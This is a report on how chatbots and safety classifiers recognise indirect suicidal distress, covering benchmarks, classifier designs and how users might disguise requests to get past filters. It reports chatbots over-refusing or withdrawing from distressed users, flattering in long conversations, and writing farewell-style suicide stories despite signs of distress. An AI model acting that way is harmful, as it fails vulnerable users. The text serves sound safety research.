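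| Check for a disguise | Nothing looks like an attack | The fictional framing adds to the suspicion |
| Act | No flag, so the filter prompts no offer of help | The chatbot refuses |

The first user gets no help from the filter, although the chatbot might still interpret her correctly. If she then says plainly that she wants to die, the filter will probably flag the message and the chatbot will refuse to continue. She would reasonably conclude that hinting doesn't work and that speaking openly ends the conversation.

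The second user gets the same refusal whether she is a novelist, an attacker or someone writing her own goodbye, although a refusal is the right response only to the attacker. If her request had been gentler and had not mentioned suicide, the filter might have let it through, and a person in crisis could have received a polished goodbye without anyone asking how she was.

Lowering the threshold would let the filter flag the stretcher message too, but as long as every flag leads to a refusal, it would also turn the first user away sooner.

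## How well do chatbots recognise indirect distress, especially in fiction?

A chatbot can respond well to a message that its safety classifier misses, as Ash usually did. In tests published in 2026, the leading models recognised most simulated crises and almost never encouraged suicide. They did worse when a user in distress asked for a piece of writing. Most were willing to help with a story about suicide even when the conversation suggested the story was about the user.

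### Early tests

In one early test, a user says they have just lost their job, then asks about tall bridges in New York City. The test became famous in 2025 through research on whether language models should replace therapists. Koetsier reports in *Fixing AI's massive suicide problem* that the AI journaling company Rosebud put five crisis prompts to 22 models, and every model failed at least once. Most of them answered the bridge question by listing bridges and ignored the distress.

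This failure is hard to interpret because the same list of bridges could come from a model that didn't connect the two sentences, or from one that did but inferred that the user was probably a tourist having a bad week. Also, once a question is famous, developers can train their models to answer it well without improving how they handle other hints of distress.

*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025) introduced a much larger test, with more than 1,200 simulated cases. Each case combines suicidal expressions with a stressful situation and distorted thinking, such as taking one setback as proof that nothing will ever improve. The cases also use patterns from the Death/Suicide Implicit Association Test, which measures how strongly people associate themselves with death. Eight widely used models, tested with several kinds of prompt, often failed to recognise the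 suicidal thoughts. The researchers knew the right answer because they had built those thoughts into every case, but nobody knows it in advance when a real user writes "there's not much point any longer".

*Between Help and Harm* (2025) used existing text instead, collecting more than 2,000 user inputs from 12 public sources and defining six categories of mental health crisis. GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and Llama 4 Scout had to identify the category of each input and write a reply. The researchers rated each reply on a five-point scale from harmful to fully appropriate. They concluded that a developer's safety work matters more to the quality of crisis replies than the model's size or whether its weights are public. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano were small, cheap models even in 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models could do.

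Testing the two tasks separately was a good idea because a model may correctly identify a crisis when a researcher asks it to, but ignore the same crisis when a user asks for something else.

### Noticing, acting and declining

To handle the farewell story well, a chatbot has to notice that the user may be in distress and act on this, for instance by asking about it or suggesting where to get help. It also has to decline any part of the task that could make things worse, though there may still be plenty it can help with.

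Suppose the user wrote an hour ago that nobody would miss them, and now asks for the story in which a character says goodbye to everyone. Here is how four possible replies compare:

| Reply | Noticed the distress? | Acted on it? | Declined the harmful part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the story without comment | Can't tell | No | No |
| Refuses without explanation | Can't tell | No | Yes |
| Writes the goodbye and adds a helpline number | Probably | Partly | No |
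| Asks whether the goodbye is the user's own before writing anything | Yes | Yes | Yes, for now |

A test that only checks for refusals would pass the second reply and fail the third, while a test that only looks for a helpline number would fail the second and pass the third. Either result could be published as a "suicide safety" score.

Models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series scored near the maximum on tests of reframed self-harm requests, which older models had failed. But most of those requests are for information that a chatbot should withhold from everyone, so a model can pass without working out who is asking. It would need to work that out for the farewell story.

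### Stories and farewell notes

The broadest evidence on fiction comes from Transluce. It evaluated 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Transluce created 157 simulated users, many designed to be difficult, and had them talk to the models in conversations that averaged about 20 messages. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

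Half of the 14 behaviours in Transluce's evaluation have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half, which Transluce identified while running the evaluation, are more exploratory. One of these is creative writing that seems to be about the user's own suicide, which Transluce calls a gray area.

Recent models have improved on the better-understood behaviours. Transluce found almost no instances of them endorsing or facilitating suicide, and they were much more likely than older models to help users connect with other people. The newest models also reinforced delusions or mania less often, in roughly 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Chinese models did worse overall and were less likely to direct users to real people.

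Finding "almost no instances" in Transluce's test doesn't rule out failures that are rare but still affect many people at ChatGPT's scale. If Transluce divided its 50,000 conversations evenly, each variant had about 650. A model that never failed in 650 independent conversations could still have a true failure rate of nearly 1 in 200, at the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. That rate would affect more than 5,000 of 1.2 million people a week. The real rate is probably far lower, because Transluce deliberately chose hard cases.

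Many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. Transluce's announcement reports that recent models were still willing to do creative writing when details suggested that it was about the user's own suicide, and gives the rates for each model in an interactive table. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that most models helped too readily with such writing, farewell notes and similar tasks, including in conversations where they should have recognised the user's distress. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that models "aren't great" at detecting such distress and help with the task anyway.

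Transluce's account suggests that models help with stories much more readily than with farewell notes, although Axios mentions the two together. Transluce describes help with preparing for death as "few remaining instances", and gives farewell notes to loved ones as an example. A plausible reason is that a farewell note is addressed to real people, so the request is itself a strong reason for concern, while the same words from a fictional character have an innocent explanation.

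Schwettmann's explanation that models are bad at detecting distress is probably incomplete. Axios also reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the suicide-related story anyway. A model that does this seems to have detected some sign of possible distress.

A less flattering interpretation is that the model adds a helpline number whenever a text mentions suicide, whoever wrote it. A novelist would then get the same number as a person in crisis, so the number wouldn't be evidence that the model had recognised distress. If models miss the distress, they need to get better at connecting a story with what the user said earlier, but better detection won't help much if they already detect it and write the story anyway. Testers could distinguish between these explanations by giving a model the same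 request from a user with no signs of distress and checking whether the reply changes.

Adding a helpline number is still an improvement, since older models were more likely to produce the harmful content without expressing any concern.

It is also uncertain how much harm the stories do. Writing a goodbye for a character might bring someone relief or help them rehearse a real one, and a test with simulated users can't show which, so Transluce has good reason to keep this behaviour separate from the clinically validated ones. There is more reason to worry when a story includes the user's real life, because it is then harder to treat as pure invention. Schwettmann told Axios that a friend had shared suicide fiction that Claude had been writing for them, in which Claude predicted how Schwettmann might react, though this is only one anecdote.

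Role-play with a companion chatbot may be riskier than asking a general assistant for a story, because the companion is designed to stay in character. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* describes a study, published in October 2025, in which Brewster and his colleagues used simulated teenagers to compare general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini with companion products such as Character.AI. The companions did worse on all five measures, which included referring users to resources and recognising when a human professional should take over. The companions may also have used weaker models or fewer safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show that staying in character caused the difference.

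### Recognising a crisis but not doing enough about it

The most detailed evidence on the gap between noticing distress and acting on it comes from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of its 718 simulated conversations. Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria for a good final reply, such as naming the specific crisis service the situation calls for. A language model drafted most of the lists, and clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria. Clinicians also weighted each criterion, and a model's score is the share of the total weight that its reply earns.

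The best of the 25 models, Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Four of the seven groups of criteria correspond roughly to the three abilities:

| What the criteria cover | Median model | Best result by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Giving resources the user can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalating | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |

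Models were good at avoiding harm, fairly good at identifying the crisis, and much weaker at calming the situation. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception, meeting only 20.2% of the criteria for identifying the crisis.

The models fully recognised the crisis in 36,337 scored conversations, but in 12,824 of these they missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified. That rate, 35.3%, is the figure that received the most attention. A reply could be counted as missing an action if it gave a general crisis line but omitted a more suitable service. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, a TIME article (Nix, 2026), therefore made the problem sound worse than it was when it introduced the research by saying that chatbots spot distress well but "frequently fail to refer users to resources".

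Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations more closely. In 94.5%, the model offered some route to human help, though sometimes only in an earlier reply, and in 77% it named a crisis line or emergency service. It offered no route in 5.5%. Applied to the whole set, that is about 2% of the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis. In 12.5% of the 200, the model had offered a route earlier but left it out of its final reply. The most common failure was incomplete or generic advice.

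Models seem to leave these things out even though they can recognise what is missing. Rein and colleagues paired replies that failed a criterion with replies that met it, and asked the model that had written the failing reply which message was better to send. They also showed it the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the weight lost on failed criteria, the model identified the reply that met the criterion but did not think it was the better message. For only about 4%, the model could not tell the two apart even when shown the criterion.

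The models' preference for their own replies may sometimes have been justified. When they had missed a resource, they explicitly defended the omission 39.4% of the time. The share that preferred the alternative rose from 10.4% to 34.0% when another model, rather than a clinician, had written it. So part of the disagreement was about how the clinicians' answers were written, not about whether to offer help. The experiment compares finished replies, so it doesn't explain why a model wrote the weaker one in the first place.

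Length also complicates the scores, because longer replies can satisfy more criteria. One model that led on five of the seven groups wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for a typical model. A simple adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. Some of the extra length was presumably useful, since a safety plan takes space, but someone in crisis may not want to read such a long reply. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the total score matches clinicians' overall judgement of a reply.

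The benchmark is less informative about indirect distress than its size suggests. Rein and colleagues labelled each conversation as implicit or explicit, but their main results compare scores by age, stage of crisis and harmful intent, not by that label. The closest substitute is the comparison by intent, in which conversations that expressed only vague malaise scored 71.6% and those that named a specific method or target scored 70.7%. The vaguer conversations did not have a lower overall score, but each conversation had its own criteria, and the criteria for the vaguer ones may have been easier to meet.

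Clinicians also agreed least on whether a reply had identified the crisis. The criteria didn't specify whether a chatbot had to name the distress or could show in some other way that it understood. If a chatbot replied warmly to the stretcher metaphor but never mentioned suicide, one clinician could pass the reply and another could fail it.

### Longer conversations

Most DistressBench conversations are short, and the longest have five user messages. People often hint at distress over a much longer stretch, and several tests from 2026 try to capture this.

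In May 2026, the company mpathic released mPACT, a set of 300 role plays that clinicians designed to include both explicit and subtle signs of risk. mpathic tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), trained psychologists conduct the conversations, which is a strength because they can adapt to what the chatbot says. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) concludes that the models avoid harm but need to give more support in high-risk conversations. mpathic works with leading AI labs, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, which could push its conclusions in either direction.

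VERA-MH, which Belli and colleagues developed, uses a language model to play the users, scores the conversations against one set of clinical criteria and produces a report card for each chatbot. It assesses whether a chatbot is safe, not whether it helps people get better. Its first results covered models from four leading providers. Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* (2026) announced findings in February. Rein and colleagues cite separate research, by a team that includes several of VERA-MH's creators, which also found models better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. That research used different conversations, criteria and judges, which makes the pattern more believable.

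*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, describes SIM-VAIL, which pairs a chatbot with simulated users who each have a particular psychiatric vulnerability and a particular aim for the conversation. Including an aim is useful because the same state of mind can lead one person to ask for comfort and another to ask for a story. SIM-VAIL scores individual turns on 13 clinical measures, so it can show how replies change during a conversation. Some of its developers work at Microsoft AI.

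A chatbot may also notice distress and respond by withdrawing. Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk* reports this in one chatbot. Such a chatbot would do well on a test for harmful content because it says less and less, but to the user its withdrawal could feel much like a refusal from a misuse filter.

OpenAI has said that its safeguards can weaken as conversations get longer, but the benchmarks provide only limited support for this pattern across chatbots. In DistressBench, models scored 74.2% in conversations with one user message and 68.5% in those with several, though the longer conversations may have been harder or had stricter criteria. Rein and colleagues tried to find the point at which replies deteriorated, but gave up because the clinicians who labelled each turn agreed hardly more often than chance.

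They also published 20 much longer conversations, of roughly 40 exchanges each, between trained testers and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Eighteen contained at least one violation, most often flattery or excessive agreement. But the testers were trying to provoke failures and used only one model, so these results can't be used to estimate how often long conversations go wrong.

### Why the results differ

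Headlines about these tests can seem to contradict each other because their figures measure different things. Brewster and his colleagues found that general assistants gave no appropriate referral in about 25% of conversations with simulated teenagers, while the DistressBench failure rate is 35% or 2%, depending on what counts as a failure. A chatbot that gives a generic crisis line to someone who needs a more specific service would fail the strictest standard but pass the loosest.

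The simulated users differ too. In DistressBench, the user's messages are fixed in advance, so if a chatbot asks "Are you thinking about suicide?", as a clinician would, the next message can't respond to the question. A language model playing the user can answer, but it may do so more clearly or cooperatively than a frightened person would. Transluce tried to reduce this problem by using anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied from real ChatGPT and Claude conversations.

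A more serious limitation is that most users in these tests are in crisis. All 718 DistressBench conversations simulate a person in crisis, and Transluce describes the users in its conversations the same way. A chatbot that treated every farewell story as a suicide note would therefore appear excellent at recognising distress, and only a test that included novelists making the same requests would reveal the error.

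Using real conversations avoids the problem of unrealistic simulated users. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real transcripts to test how chatbots respond to delusions, and the Ash audit did something similar for suicide risk. But real transcripts are private, and nobody can rerun the same person's crisis with a different model. Simulation allows that comparison, so Transluce can say with some confidence that models have improved.

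Relying on AI judges is probably a smaller problem than it sounds. The three judges in DistressBench agreed with individual clinicians somewhat more than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.73 against 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick, was the worst model at recognising crises in its own conversations, but checking a reply against a written criterion is a much easier task, and a panel of three different judges ranked the models almost identically. The judges can only be as good as the criteria, though, and clinicians found the criteria for noticing distress the hardest to apply consistently.

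Many tests reach a model through its API, the connection that developers use to build their own products. The API can lack safeguards found in the consumer app, such as helpline banners and the notification of a trusted contact. It can also include filters that the tester didn't ask for. One model in DistressBench returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user's distress was escalating, but only 0.8% in those about planning a suicide. A test that counts refusals would have recorded every empty reply as a success.

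API tests may not show what a company's users see, so Transluce checked the consumer apps with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Apart from the helpline banners, models were not generally safer in the apps. Someone who asks for the farewell story in an app may therefore get much the same story as through the API, with a banner next to it.

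## How can a classifier be built to tell the two apart?

Developers have become fairly good at separating people at risk from people who only sound at risk, but they have done much less to detect whether someone chose their wording to get past a filter. That may be because much of the best work on suicide risk comes from companies that run mental health chatbots, whose users presumably have less reason to evade filters.

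### MindGuard, step by step

MindGuard is a pair of small classifiers that the health company Sword Health released in February 2026. To build them, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (*MindGuard*, 2026) first rethought the labels with clinical psychologists. Each user message is labelled safe, a self-harm risk or a risk of harm to others. The "safe" label has its own definition, which covers depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma with no sign of current risk, and metaphors such as "I'm drowning in work". The self-harm label covers both direct and indirect suicidal thoughts, and past attempts if the person links them to how they feel now.

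To get training data, the researchers wrote roughly 300 scenarios with input from clinical experts. One language model played the patient, and another played an AI therapist that hadn't seen the scenario. Some of the simulated patients became more suicidal as they talked, some stayed ambiguous, and some calmed down. Others only discussed something like a career change.

Another model then labelled every patient message. It read all of a patient's messages together, including later ones, and the researchers used the majority label from five attempts. They then retrained two versions of Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier, on the resulting 5,812 labelled messages, 62.1% of which were safe.

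MindGuard predicts whether each new message calls for a different response, using only that message and the conversation so far. The model that labelled its training data could also see later messages. Suppose a patient writes "there's not much point any longer" early on and describes a plan ten minutes later. The labelling model might mark the first remark as a risk because of the second, just as hindsight affects relatives' accounts after a suicide. From such labels, MindGuard could learn to detect early signs of risk or to flag remarks that usually don't indicate it.

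The safe examples are probably as important as the risky ones. Many of them look alarming because they include histories of trauma and metaphors about death and violence. By contrast, the harmless messages in Verily's test were routine, and most of the training prompts in *Reflect-Guard* were harmful. A classifier trained on few harmless messages about death has little chance of learning to recognize them.

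More debatably, MindGuard's safe training examples include passive suicidal thoughts when the person also has strong protective factors, such as close family. On the Columbia scale, the same person would be at low risk rather than no risk. In a therapy chatbot, "safe" means that the conversation about those thoughts can continue as before, which may well be right. In a general-purpose chatbot, the same label might mean that nobody asks the person about them.

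### How MindGuard performed

For the test, ten psychologists each played several patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three other psychologists labelled a sample of the results. For each message, the labellers saw only the conversation up to that point, so later messages didn't influence their labels. The test set has 1,134 user messages from 67 conversations, and the labellers judged 3.7% unsafe.

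Farinhas and colleagues set each classifier to catch 90% of the unsafe messages, then compared the share of safe messages each one wrongly flagged. The last column converts those rates into approximate numbers of messages.

| Classifier | False positive rate at 90% sensitivity | False positive rate at 95% sensitivity | Safe messages wrongly flagged at 90%, of about 1,092 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 3.1% | 5.4% | 34 |
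| MindGuard 4B | 4.1% | 5.5% | 45 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.6% | 8.8% | 72 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 8.4% | 13.3% | 92 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | 15.0% | 25.7% | 164 |

The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, so the smaller MindGuard beat a classifier 30 times as large. The last row is the most informative comparison because MindGuard 8B started from Qwen3Guard 8B. Retraining cut the false positive rate from 15.0% to 3.1%. Part of the gain may come from the new definitions, since Qwen3Guard had to use its own categories.

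New definitions alone don't reliably solve the problem. The researchers gave MindGuard's three categories to Llama Guard and to gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI classifier that applies written policies. The larger versions did well, but the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard had to flag 82.2% of safe messages to catch 90% of the unsafe ones.

These figures rest on only about 42 unsafe messages, roughly half of which were about harm to other people. If a classifier catches 38 of 42, a standard 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 77% to 97%. The true interval should be somewhat wider, because the 42 messages came from 17 conversations, and messages from the same conversation tend to resemble each other. It is fairly safe to conclude that MindGuard is better than the model it started from, but its lead over Llama Guard 3 8B is much less certain.

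The psychologists' labels were also less settled than they first appear. All three agreed on 94.4% of messages, yet their agreement coefficient, Krippendorff's alpha, was only 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The coefficient works like this:

agreement coefficient = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Nearly every message was safe, so psychologists who assigned a few "unsafe" labels at random would still have agreed most of the time. Based on the published figures, any two of them would have disagreed on about 8.7% of messages by chance. They disagreed on about 3.7%, or 57% less. The three were split on about 64 messages, more than the 42 that ended up with an unsafe label.

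The researchers also ran 725 simulated conversations to test whether MindGuard changed a chatbot's behaviour. In each one, a simulated patient first mentioned an ordinary problem, such as stress at work, and then revealed a crisis. Without a classifier, the chatbot GLM-4.6 carried on as normal in 25.1% of the conversations. With MindGuard 4B flagging when to intervene, this fell to 7.6%. But GLM-4.6 both labelled MindGuard's training data and judged the results of this test. If GLM-4.6 overlooks some signs of a crisis, MindGuard may have learned to overlook them too, and the test wouldn't reveal this.

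Farinhas and colleagues call these conversations "attacks" and count an attack as successful when the chatbot misses the crisis. Although these terms are used for filter evasion, the simulated patients were disclosing distress. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether MindGuard can recognise someone trying to get forbidden information.

### Adding a second check

Sword Health has since added a second step, which it calls a pass-gate. According to Areias, Botelho and colleagues in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, the pass-gate checks each flag against written clinical criteria before the chatbot changes its response. Neither an abstract discussion of suicide nor a past attempt counts as a crisis by itself, but a past attempt can't rule out current risk either. If a statement is ambiguous, the system seeks clarification before deciding.

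The pass-gate cut the false positive rate from 10.0% to 1.6% on the suicide and self-harm messages from NVIDIA's public collection, while sensitivity fell only from 88.8% to 87.7%. On *CRADLE Bench*, the clinician-labelled test of mental health crises, the false positive rate fell from 7.5% to 5.9% and sensitivity from 89.0% to 88.1%.

The system did much worse in full conversations with 200 simulated patients, some designed to deflect questions, play down their problems or tell stories. It flagged only 57% of the messages that experts had marked as risky. This result should be taken seriously because a classifier is likely to miss people who deflect and minimise, though there may be a fairly harmless explanation. Once a crisis has begun, an expert might mark several messages in a row, and a system that responded only to the first would be scored as missing the rest.

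### Ash: two systems that work independently

Slingshot AI uses a similar sequence in Ash, its mental health chatbot. The first stage of Ash's safety classifier turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm. Slingshot AI tuned this stage for high sensitivity. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards false alarms. This second stage can only remove flags, so the classifier cannot catch messages that the first stage misses.

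When both stages agree, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns. The conversational model separately determines how to respond. The classifier has no access to that model's replies or internal state, so one mistake is less likely to affect both.

The audit of 20,000 real conversations suggests that this independence is useful. Clinicians confirmed that the classifier had missed 80 cases, and the conversational model provided crisis resources in all but three of them. If the two systems tended to fail on the same people, far more of these cases should have gone without resources.

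All three of those cases involved non-suicidal self-injury. In one, the user typed an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session. In another, Ash got the user to promise to contact someone but didn't mention a helpline. In the last, Ash calmed the user without giving any resources, and the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away. Stamatis and colleagues rightly counted all three as failures, although the last may have been a better conversation than many that passed.

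The classifier alone looks less impressive, with a sensitivity of at most 85%. It had detected 456 of the conversations that the audit's screening model flagged, but clinicians didn't review those. The 85% figure (456 out of 536) assumes they were all real cases, so the classifier's sensitivity was lower if some were false alarms.

When the user with the private code of shapes and colours began sending messages that contained only the code, the classifier did not flag them, but the conversational model connected them to the earlier explanation and gave the user crisis resources.

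A filter trained to detect evasion might have flagged the coded messages and treated the user as an attacker. But the user had explained the code to the chatbot, which someone trying to deceive it would be unlikely to do. A classifier would need that earlier explanation to recognize either the danger or the lack of deception.

A language model chose which conversations the clinicians would review in the audit, so the classifier, Ash and the audit could all have missed a disclosure that language models generally fail to recognise. The random sample of 600 conversations is valuable for this reason, even though it contained only six real cases. Ash gave crisis resources in all six, but with so few cases the true rate at which it does so could be as low as 54.1%. The estimate of the screening model's specificity, 99.2%, is much more precise (95% confidence interval 98.1% to 99.7%).

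In all 600 conversations, Stamatis and colleagues found no case that went without resources, so the upper limit for such failures is about 0.5% of conversations. That would be up to 100 failures across the 20,000, compared with the three they found. The real number is probably much closer to three, but the sample can't prove it. The audit also included only people who had agreed to share their data, and they may write more openly than other users.

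Ash may catch so many cases partly because it is cautious with everyone. Stamatis and colleagues also asked it questions about suicide that clinicians had rated by risk. Three GPT-5 models answered the very low-risk questions directly every time, while Ash did so about 5% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that Ash's low rate could reflect good judgement or indiscriminate avoidance. Ash would frustrate someone researching suicide statistics, but such a person has little reason to use a mental health chatbot.

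### Checking the reply instead of the user

A classifier can avoid judging who the user is by reading only what the chatbot writes. Mila, an AI institute, and ROOST, which promotes open-source safety tools, have released such a classifier. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes a small model that detects replies that encourage suicide or self-harm, or give instructions for suicide. It can run on an ordinary computer, and developers can choose how many false alarms to accept in return for fewer misses.

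The classifier's F1 was 0.99 on 1,200 artificial examples. Its sensitivity was about 0.89 on a smaller handwritten set of chatbot replies with indirect and coded wording, so that figure doesn't measure how well it recognises indirect distress. ROOST also says that the classifier needs testing on real replies and doesn't yet handle context or longer conversations well.

This approach suits the farewell story in one respect, which is that the classifier doesn't have to work out why the user wants the story. The system should withhold practical information about suicide no matter who asks.

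But a reply can fail someone without containing anything harmful. The chatbots that answered a question about bridges with a list of bridges did not encourage anything, so a filter for encouragement would not block their replies. A beautifully written goodbye with no practical detail might also get through. Mila plans to build classifiers that read the user's messages as well, and its current classifier makes most sense as an addition to those.

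### Signals over time

MindGuard uses only the current conversation, and Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss risk that builds up gradually. Two other projects have tried to use a longer record.

In *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals*, Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) studied 500 Reddit users who eventually posted on a suicide support forum and 500 who had never posted in any mental health community. They trained a model on what the first group wrote before that post. Psychologists read the earlier posts of 150 of these users and found no explicit suicidal content for 87% of them. The other 13% had expressed only vague distress.

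The researchers then added replies from other people and posts by the ten most prominent users in each person's network. This improved detection by an average of 10% over models that used only the person's own history. The best model was right about 95% of the time.

The score is remarkably high for posts that hardly mention suicide, but it probably overstates how well the method detects suicidal thoughts. The comparison group had never taken part in any mental health forum, so the model could do well by recognising people who were generally unhappy. A harder test would compare people who went on to disclose suicidal thoughts with equally distressed people who did not have such thoughts. In addition, half of the users in the study were real cases, a far higher share than any chatbot will see. The method also uses what a person's acquaintances write, and few people would expect a safety system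 to judge them by that.

OpenAI has tried a narrower form of memory in ChatGPT. A model trained for safety writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If a user said yesterday that nobody would miss them and opens a new conversation today to ask for the farewell story, ChatGPT could use a note to connect the two.

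OpenAI reported in May 2026 that the rate of safe responses in difficult suicide and self-harm tests rose by 50% within long conversations. Across separate conversations, it rose by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Testers liked ordinary replies about equally with and without the notes, which suggests that the notes don't make ChatGPT overcautious in everyday use.

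The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If a note wrongly attributes a character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist, ChatGPT could keep misreading the novelist's requests until the note expires. Notes help most when they record what the user said, including that a passage was fiction, and not just a conclusion about the user.

### How far labellers agree

A classifier can only be as good as the labels it learns from, and how much people agree on those labels varies widely. The coefficients below are only roughly comparable because they aren't all calculated the same way.

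| Who labelled | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians, for Verily | Single messages, crisis or not | 0.99 |
| Three AI models, for Keido Labs | Messages in scripted conversations, crisis or not | 0.80 |
| Three psychologists, for Sword Health | Messages in role-played therapy, by type of risk | 0.57 |

Nelson and colleagues report nearly perfect agreement between labellers for Verily, which is much less surprising given how few of the messages were ambiguous. Agreement falls when labellers have to judge ambiguous remarks in a longer conversation, as Rein and colleagues found with their turn-by-turn labels for DistressBench. High agreement can therefore mean that a dataset is too easy to test whether a classifier can recognise indirect distress.

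In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash assess 3,000 messages. The models disagreed about whether there was a crisis in only 204 of the messages (6.8%). But most messages involved no crisis, and the published rates imply that the models disagreed on about 40% of the messages that at least one of them had flagged. They agreed much less on how empathetic the replies were, with an agreement coefficient of 0.24.

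Keeman and Keeman also compared the models with a psychologist on 173 messages. The psychologist found a crisis in about 12. Claude missed 2 of these and flagged 15 messages that the psychologist hadn't. All three models raised extra flags more often than they missed a crisis, which is the safer mistake if a person reviews the flags. The comparison can't show who was right in each case, because it relied on one psychologist, who had also helped design the test.

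Developers increasingly use AI models to label training data, as Sword Health did. It asked one model five times, which removes some random errors but not misunderstandings that the model repeats each time. It seems sensible to have clinicians label the hardest messages and models label the obvious ones. The clinicians should also record their disagreements. If two psychologists hear a suicidal thought in "my time is up" and one hears a calm remark about age, a majority label of "unsafe" hides how uncertain the case is.

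Sword Health, Slingshot AI, Verily, OpenAI and Keido Labs all tested their own products in this research, and Mila and ROOST ran the early tests of theirs. Independent results would deserve more weight, because a developer chooses the test, the comparison products and often the definition of success. The developers' results could still be right, and Sword Health has published its models and test data so that others can check its results.

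### Scoring risk and evasion separately

The main thing still missing is a classifier that separately scores whether the user may be at risk and whether they are trying to get past a filter. The woman who described the hospital stretcher should score fairly high for risk and near zero for evasion. Someone who says that nobody would miss them, and then spends an hour disguising a question the chatbot refused, should score high on both.

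Separate scores would also allow separate thresholds. A developer might want to respond to weak signs of risk, because a gentle question does little harm, but require strong evidence of evasion before restricting an account. With a single score, lowering the threshold to help more people in distress also means treating more people as attackers.

Research on the inner workings of chatbots provides some support for keeping the two apart. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, measured the activations of six language models, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They gave each model ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out anything about suicide, and calculated:

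refusal direction = average activations for harmful instructions − average activations for harmless instructions

The further a message pushes a model's activations in this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. The researchers found that the same direction helped predict which disclosures of suicidal thoughts a model would refuse, even though they calculated it without any such messages. Some models may therefore turn away a suicidal person through the same mechanism that makes them refuse to help with a crime.

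Mainly a few small models refused or deflected disclosures. Of the eight chatbots whose replies Goel and colleagues tested, Phi-4-mini did so for 21% to 28% of disclosures, depending on the dataset, and most of the others hardly ever did. Suppressing the refusal direction made models engage more, but it didn't reliably make their replies safer. Telling them that the message expressed suicidal thoughts didn't either, but giving them a response protocol written with clinicians did. So an accurate risk score is of limited use if the chatbot receives it without instructions on how to respond.

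Nobody seems to have published a study that scores both suicide risk and filter evasion on the same set of messages. Several come close:

- Szoke (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested a monitor that reads whole conversations and labels self-harm and misuse separately. On 100 conversations written by clinicians, many with only subtle signs of risk, it identified every user with thoughts of self-harm (95% confidence interval 84% to 100%) and 85% of the misuse. But "misuse" meant using a therapy chatbot for something else, such as entertainment. A user could do that without trying to get past any filter.
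- *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) has 805 prompts in 115 sets. Within each set the task stays the same while the user's apparent purpose changes from harmless to ambiguous to malicious. It covers intent but doesn't label distress.
- *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) labels messages to AI companions and separates real distress from role-play without any. It doesn't label evasion.
- Song and colleagues have a model report suicidal intent, level of distress, metaphor and hints of farewell in separate fields, but none of the fields is for evasion.

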